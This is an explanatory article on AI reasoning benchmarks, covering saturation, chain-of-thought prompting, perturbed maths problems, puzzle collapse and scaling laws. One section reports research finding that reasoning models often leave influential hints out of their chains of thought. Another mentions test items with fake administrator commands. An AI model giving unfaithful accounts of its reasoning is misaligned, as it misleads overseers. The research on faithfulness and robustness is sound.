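| GPQA | 39%, GPT-4 (November 2023) | 94.3% on Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 2 years 3 months |
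| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | under 2 years |

These comparisons are not controlled. RoBERTa was trained on thousands of similar problems, the mathematics scores rose partly because models began to write out their steps, and most of the later figures come from the models' developers. But no change in test settings could plausibly raise GPT-2's score on MATH from 6.9 to 97 per cent.

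Several rows stop in 2024 because developers no longer report those tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. It warns that developers may omit a test because of cost or marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove the test had become too easy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models had scored above 90 per cent on tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The research group Epoch AI counts nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

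*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) generally included a question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, so the first scores were bound to be low. The paper reported a best score of 8 per cent in early 2025. By 1 April, the top score on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) was 18.57 per cent, though that ranking left out questions with pictures.

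Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Unlike the models in the first tests, it could use tools, which may account for some of the increase. The organisers had tried to exclude questions that a web search could answer. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, models with search attempted the questions in an audit, and the organisers then removed the searchable ones and replaced some of them from a reserve.

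Scores without tools have also risen a great deal. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on it in October without tools:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

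The models tied on reasoning, and the whole difference between their total scores came from knowledge. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that Opus 5.5 was better at reasoning.

### When is a test saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Researchers disagree about the threshold. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) sets it at 80 per cent and finds that models had passed it on nearly all the reasoning benchmarks released before 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, uses 90 per cent. It also describes frontier performance as rising steadily on every major benchmark, but it measures frontier performance by the highest score to date, which can't fall.

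A fixed line ignores whether the test still tells models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead compared the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

uncertainty = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = exp(−(gap/uncertainty)²)

The index is close to 1 when the leading models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. The usual uncertainty formula sets m to the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues used √n instead because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and they did not want the largest to dominate.

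The researchers classed 29 of 60 benchmarks as high, meaning an index of at least 0.7. This count depends heavily on setting m to √n rather than n. On HLE-Diamond, the first and third models scored 68 and 60 per cent. With m = √1000, or about 32, the uncertainty is 12 percentage points and the index is 0.64, which is nearly high. With m = 1000, the uncertainty is about 2 points and the index is practically zero. When the researchers made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 per cent stayed in the same class, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many have worn out.

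The study found that larger tests were less saturated, but the formula automatically gives a larger test a lower index for any given gap between models. The share of saturated benchmarks was 43 per cent among those less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

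Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and every leading model scores nearly perfectly on it, saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task. But the leading models can also tie at 20 per cent, which would give a high saturation index even though the task is far from solved.

Testers who want to keep comparing models have to find harder questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this gets more expensive, because many people can write an easy question but few can write and verify one at the limit of human knowledge. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises making a new benchmark difficult enough that the best models initially score between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

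A method that takes less work is to remove the easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72 per cent. If Astra also got the 30 discarded questions right, it would score 84 per cent on the full set. The firm had already dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated in September 2026, less than three years after GPQA came out.

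### Why writing out the steps helps

Much of the rise in mathematics scores began with a change to the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in the prompt and varied only whether the solutions showed their steps. Google's PaLM got 17.9 per cent of GSM8K problems right when the examples gave only answers. When they also showed the steps, PaLM wrote out its own and got 56.9 per cent. The smallest version of PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly worse with the steps (4.1 per cent) than without them (4.9 per cent).

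The researchers also tested possible explanations on another Google model, LaMDA:

| What the examples contained | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| The answer, then the steps | 6.1% |
| The steps, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the model extra tokens to compute with, but they didn't help. Steps written after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit seems to come from writing intermediate results before the answer.

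Reasoning models get this habit from training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a very simple version in January 2025. Its researchers had a base model write many attempts at problems with checkable answers, without showing it how to reason. They then adjusted the model to produce more of the kind of text that led to right answers, and gave equal weight to a reward for using the required format. During training, the score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils. Because the model was otherwise the same, this rise is better evidence of what the training did than a comparison of two different products.

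### Do the steps show how the model got its answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer. DeepSeek's training rewarded correct answers, so an unfaithful chain of thought that ended in a correct answer would have earned the same reward as a faithful one.

Researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, first normally and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to A after seeing the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The researchers corrected for answers that changed by chance rather than because of the hint.

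The unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain why the models left out the hint. Some chains contained an elaborate argument for the suggested answer, which a reader would have taken for the real reason the model chose it.

A hint like this is easy to use without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR objected to generalising from such cases. Its researchers made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the chains of thought then nearly always showed that the models had used the hints. Written steps therefore seem to be a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the problem is too hard to solve without them, but they are weak evidence on easy questions.

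### Marking the answer or the steps

In the baker problem, the baker sells nine rolls in the afternoon and has nine left, so a model that stopped one step early and reported the number sold would still match the answer key. If she had sold a third of the remaining rolls, she would have sold six and had twelve left, and the model's answer would have been marked wrong.

Researchers at DeepMind measured how often models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Of the best earlier system's GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, 14.0 per cent contained a faulty step. Training that took the steps into account reduced this to 3.4 per cent. A score based only on final answers would not have shown most of that improvement.

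Marking steps can also help select an answer from a model's attempts. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral, and trained one model to score steps and another to score whole solutions by their final answers. Each model's scores were used to choose from up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. Step scores led to the right answer on 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for whole-solution scores and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

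The difference between the two kinds of marking was most obvious in the spring of 2025. Leading models were doing well on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but poorly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. When human experts marked the models' attempts for *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 per cent and no other model scored above 5 per cent. Many people concluded that the models could find answers but not prove anything. The USA olympiad results had shown a real weakness, but it lasted only a few months. That July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote complete solutions to five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

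Step marking requires expert readers or a trained judge, and either may mark a sound but unusual method wrong. Even perfect marking shows only whether the written argument is valid, since the model may have reached its answer some other way. Changing the problem is often a better way to test whether models have learned a general method. GSM-Symbolic does this by giving GSM8K problems new names and numbers.

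### Tasks that take hours

A model that answers exam questions well may still fail at a project that takes all day. METR therefore rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a few seconds to many hours. They fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h/t)))

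Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter, so the model would succeed 77 per cent of the time. It would succeed 23 per cent of the time on a four-hour task and 80 per cent of the time on a task of about 12 minutes.

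The best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour by early 2025. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, and there were too few long ones left to show where it would start to fail. A set of tasks can therefore saturate even when the results are measured on a time scale with no maximum score.

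The horizon is also easy to misread. It is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run. A task may take a person a long time because it is tedious, which hardly matters to a computer. We also can't infer much about how a model would do on an hour-long teaching task from how it does on an hour-long programming task.

Other long tests are closer to ordinary work. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files. FrontierCode 2.0 tests models on changes to real software and grades each change by whether the software's maintainers would accept it. An attempt with one serious fault scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October 2026 with 46 per cent.

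Scores on these tests depend heavily on the model's effort setting. Across the nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's index, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. The highest setting cost about ten times as much per task. A score reported for "Opus 5.5" without the setting could therefore fall almost anywhere in that range.

### What a proof establishes

A benchmark needs questions with known answers, but in mathematics a computer can also check a proposed solution to an open problem. The solver writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so a fluent but invalid argument fails.

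In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean formalisation of the generalised version, which covers a family of related functions. The proof is stronger evidence of reasoning than any exam score, because the model could not have memorised a proof that did not yet exist or guessed one by luck. It also rules out the view that language models can only recombine arguments people have already made, unless "recombine" is defined so broadly that it covers most human mathematics too.

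Anthropic reports that its latest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, so the models did not have to discover the main argument, but they had to fill in an enormous number of details without a single error. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalise a large part of the same proof, which he expected to take years.

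Lean confirms that a proof's conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A checked proof also doesn't show how much of the work the model did, how much came from the people guiding it, or how many attempts failed first.

If a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand tries, the checker can discard the other 999, and the proof is still valid. Selecting the best sample was misleading for GPT-2's unicorn story because it misrepresented the typical one, but a theorem needs only one correct proof. Most everyday work has no such checker. A person who asks for travel directions or a summary of a contract gets one answer and may not notice a mistake, so they depend on how often the model is right. The Humanity's First Exam results, in which the same generation of models sometimes miscounted coffee mugs, are a much better guide to that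 reliability than any theorem.

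## Do models still fail when familiar problems are altered or made longer?

A model may do well on a published exam question because it has memorised the answer. Testers can check for this by altering the question, as people did with a few of Marcus's prompts and researchers later did with thousands of school arithmetic problems. The problem about the baker's rolls, for example, could change in three ways:

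| Change | Altered problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A potter fills 4 shelves with 12 mugs each. He sells 30 in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? | 9, as before |
| Numbers | A baker makes 6 trays of 15 rolls. She sells 40 in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? | 25 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original problem, plus "Five of the rolls are a little smaller than the others." | 9, as before |

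A model that works out the answer needs the same steps in every version. One that has memorised "9" will fail when the numbers change, and one that has learned to subtract whenever a problem mentions "smaller" will fail on the third version. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence of memorisation or a shortcut, but only if the altered problems are no harder than the originals.

### GSM-Symbolic

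The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but larger for several small models, such as Gemma 2 9B. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training.

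Scores also varied from one set to another. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but any model that makes mistakes will show some spread. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 100 equally hard problems, the standard deviation of its score would be

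√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The gap would be narrower if some problems were harder than others. The spread therefore adds little to what the error rate already shows.

The researchers also made problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a third rate lowers the cost to $24, and adding a discount lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the drops got larger. But even someone who understands a longer problem has more chances to make a mistake.

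Models failed most strikingly when a problem included irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, the strongest model tested, became significantly less accurate.

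Some models showed no clear difference when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail, but others that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. This explains the errors on the kiwi problem well, but it is a stronger claim than the tests with changed names and numbers support, because some models' scores barely changed on those.

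### How much of the drop was real?

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, May 2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. Its statistical model accounts for some templates being harder than others. Without this adjustment, 50 versions of one difficult problem would count as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

The change in score from original to altered problems was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models. The other 12 may also have been affected, because a comparison with only 100 original problems could easily miss a real drop of two or three points. Eight is also many more than the one in 20 expected by chance, although the models' results are not independent because they all answered the same questions.

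The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which the original study had overlooked. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so each extra digit raises the total by about one. The baker's numbers, 4, 12 and 30, give a total of 3.2, and making each of them ten times as large would give 6.2. When they corrected for this total, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Those models may have had more trouble with arithmetic than with working out what to calculate.

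The researchers then changed the format of the solved examples in the prompt. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four new formats. The results suggested different causes in different models:

| Model | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | The drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading | Losing track of which number belonged to what |
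| Phi-2 | The drop disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run | Weak arithmetic |
| Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B | The drop appeared only with the original format, and larger numbers had little or no effect | Patterns learned in training |
| Llama 3 8B | New wording led to many empty answers | Trouble following an unfamiliar format while solving a problem |

These explanations are guesses based on the models' behaviour, and some of the changes may only reflect sensitivity to format. Still, they make it hard to defend a single explanation for all the models. The re-evaluation did not cover the kiwi problems, so those failures stand. It also left out OpenAI's models and all models newer than the original study.

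### Altered problems and newer models

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They had language models rewrite each problem with a new story but the same calculation and answer. For example, a problem about the spread of a plague might become one about a rumour. Two people checked every rewritten problem. The researchers also applied the method to problems from GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, a collection with a wider range of changes.

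| Change to the GSM8K problems | Average drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| Several kinds of change (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 |
| New names, numbers and story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus changes and a new story | 13.5 |

Changing only the names and numbers lowered these models' scores little, but combining changes lowered them more. Reasoning models did only slightly better than the others. Newer versions did not always do better either. With new names and numbers, GPT-5's score fell by 1.3 points and GPT-5.1's by 5.2 points at the same reasoning setting.

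These figures probably overstate how much a new story lowers scores. Before the main test, the researchers gave the rewritten problems to three other models and discarded many of those that all three solved, but they did not filter the original problems this way. Even if rewriting made problems no harder on average, discarding the easy ones would lower the scores. At the strictest setting, where the researchers discarded every rewritten problem that all three models solved, the average relative drop reached about 28 per cent.

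Some rewrites changed the calculation as well as the story. In one version, a shopper goes to a store with $1,100 and spends all but $11. He buys four items at 25 cents and the rest at a dollar, so he bought 1,088 of the dollar items. In another, a shopper "spent $1100" and ended up with 1 per cent of her money as change. Singh and colleagues describe the second version as often harder. Taken literally, its answer is 1,099, because she spent the whole $1,100. A model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong despite reading the problem correctly.

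The study also found signs of memorisation. Some faulty rewrites changed numbers so that the original answer no longer fitted, but models sometimes gave it anyway.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (August 2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, using seven kinds of change at up to five levels of severity. The table below shows some of the results. Except in the first row, the scores give more weight to versions whose text changed more.

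| Version | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Reworded | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini, while o1-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, had subtracted the small kiwis. The comparison is inexact because a clearly irrelevant sentence is easier to ignore than one containing a number that seems relevant. Still, this result and the small drops for new names and numbers suggest that simple alterations no longer make stronger models fail as dramatically as models did in 2024.

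Conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator, lowered every model's score. Whether this is a failure of reasoning is debatable, because a model may follow an order to use the wrong operation even when it could identify the right one.

All four models also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, such as a baker who sells 60 of her 48 rolls. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed out the impossibility only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise usually calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, pointed it out 47 per cent of the time. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the models to give one, but this can't be the whole explanation because they noticed missing information at least 92 per cent of the time with the same prompt.

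### The Illusion of Thinking

Word problems are awkward to make harder in a controlled way, because a new clause can change several things at once. In June 2025, a team at Apple that included four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers used puzzles whose size they could adjust while keeping the rules the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | A size at which models failed |
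|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
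| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a new order | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. A solution counted as wrong if it contained a single illegal move.

On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and wrote less. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

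Reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, they unexpectedly started to write less. Most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The decline was strongest in o3-mini.

The researchers then put a method for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so a model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found the same for Checker Jumping, but the method they supplied was a trial-and-error search through possible moves. Following this search step by step could take far more work than writing out the solution, so the second result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

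Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and suggested that the models faced a basic limit. The press covered the paper widely, and critics replied within days.

### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, most of which Claude Opus wrote, argues that the design of the tests caused many of the failures. Its clearest example is River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people. The first version of the Apple paper included such cases and counted them as failures.

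Another objection was that the solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't directly explain failures at that size. Lawsen argued that models also stopped before reaching the limit, and cited a response in which a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short.

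Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. The models could therefore produce the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have reproduced it from their training data.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They replied that the first mistake in a solution usually came long before any limit on length. With 10 disks, which need 1,023 moves, it typically came within about the first 100. They added that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. They compared letting a model write a program to letting a student use software in a mathematics exam meant to test understanding.

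The three-pair failures were the best evidence in the paper, because neither impossible puzzles nor long answers could explain them. But they did not occur in every model. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on river crossings that had a solution. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size the Apple team had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs.

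Even with 100 pairs of actors and agents, the river-crossing puzzle is easy if the boat holds four people. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their own agent. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a version that has few solutions and no such simple pattern.

Tower of Hanoi gave the opposite result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so it never had to write a long answer. It still failed with about 8 or more disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. The limit on answer length was therefore not the whole problem. But mistakes could still add up across the small batches, because one wrong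 move in any batch could spoil the solution.

### Small errors over many moves

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of solving Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is

P(success) = p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
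| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of solving the whole puzzle. On a chart of success rate against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is just as accurate on each move.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles and none with 9 disks. An 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so that success rate corresponds to 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At that accuracy, the model would solve about 3 per cent of 9-disk puzzles, so solving none in 25 attempts would be unsurprising. The drop from 8 to 9 disks is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning suddenly stopped working.

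Shojaee and colleagues also tested R1 at temperature 0 to see whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse. R1 still failed, slightly sooner, at 8 disks, so sampling was not the cause. Small errors could still have accumulated, because a model at temperature 0 can give a wrong token the highest probability, and it has many chances to do so over hundreds of moves.

The simple formula can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10, so the model made mistakes sooner on the same moves when they were part of a larger puzzle. This is better evidence of a weakness in its approach than the collapse, and it fits the finding that models wrote shorter chains of thought for the largest puzzles.

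Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. They studied long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts with DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. They suggest that the errors begin in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. In their account, small inaccuracies there add up as the text gets longer, and the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

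Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions, q, in which an error could plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, it can be compared with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
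| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, so the collapse looks even more sudden. Raju and Netrapalli's formula closely matched the results on many tasks, though it was less accurate on some and failed completely on one. They offer it as an alternative to the view that long tasks make reasoning collapse. The close match supports their explanation but does not prove it, because a formula can predict how often a model fails without identifying the cause.

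A model that fails on a long task can't be relied on to carry out that task unaided, which matters to anyone who needs all 1,023 moves. But it may still be able to apply the method, just as a person who understands long multiplication would probably make a mistake somewhere in multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand. To test this separately, a tester can pick random positions from a correct solution and ask the model for the next move.

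Occasional errors are less likely to explain failure on a short task. A model that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would complete an 11-move river crossing about 99 per cent of the time. The models that failed this puzzle, often by the fourth move, had not found the solution, which was a failure of planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, so even in mid-2025 not all reasoning models failed in this way.

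### Long problems with and without tools

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) addresses several of these objections. It creates new problems for each run, including Tower of Hanoi puzzles, checks that each has a solution, and leaves out any whose solution would not fit within a model's output limit. Among 101 models, accuracy still fell sharply as problems got harder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 per cent on the hardest group. GPT-5's overall accuracy was about 17 per cent lower without tools than with them, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano's was 44 per cent lower.

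*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) found that the performance of both small and frontier models collapsed on a task in which they had to supply only one step. Each problem has a hidden formula that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The formula has many terms, each either on or off for a given row, and the result depends on whether an odd or even number of them are on. The model receives all the terms up to some depth, along with example rows and their results, and must find the next term.

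The model has to work out the effect of the known terms on each row and cancel it. A typical row has about seven or eight known terms at depth 15, but about 128 at depth 255. If a model handled each term with 99 per cent accuracy, its chance of handling a whole row correctly would fall from about 93 per cent at depth 15 to 28 per cent at depth 255. The researchers generated the formulas at random, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The terms they supplied were always correct, so mistakes could not carry over from earlier steps.

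The models' accuracy at finding the next term collapsed as the depth grew, and smaller models collapsed at lower depths than frontier ones. Letting the models write and run code prevented the collapse in both groups.

Koplow and colleagues conclude that running code lets a model avoid carrying out a long calculation token by token, where errors build up. The model still has to work out what to calculate and write the program. Unlike Tower of Hanoi, these random formulas have no famous solution to copy, so success with code is better evidence of reasoning here than it was for the 15-disk puzzle. The result also weakens the comparison with a student who uses software in an exam, because the models had to write the software themselves and it did only the repetitive part.

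## Can results from smaller or older models predict larger ones?

Extrapolating from smaller or older models works very well for estimating a new model's average success at predicting text. It works much less well for estimating the score on a particular test, which is usually what people want to know. Companies want to know how good a model will be before spending heavily to train it, and readers wondering whether an old test result applies to today's models have much the same problem.

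### The power law for loss

Loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, extrapolates best to larger models. A model with a loss of 0 would predict every token with certainty. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how loss depends on a model's size. If a model had enough data and training, its loss followed a power law:

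L(N) = (c/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Making a model ten times as large multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever its original size. The researchers found similar laws for the amount of training text and computation. Each law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so a developer can train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to larger models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe this as a shift from trial and error to something more like engineering.

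The line holds only for one way of building models, however. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a better way in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using a formula that also includes the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.94. The two models took roughly the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, with 67.5 per cent against 60, so ranking the models by parameter count alone would have given the wrong order.

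Researchers can predict a large model's loss from far smaller models trained with the same approach. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

### Smooth loss and sudden scores

Scores on particular tasks can jump while loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues collected three examples:

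| Task and model | Smaller versions | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs, a Google model | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

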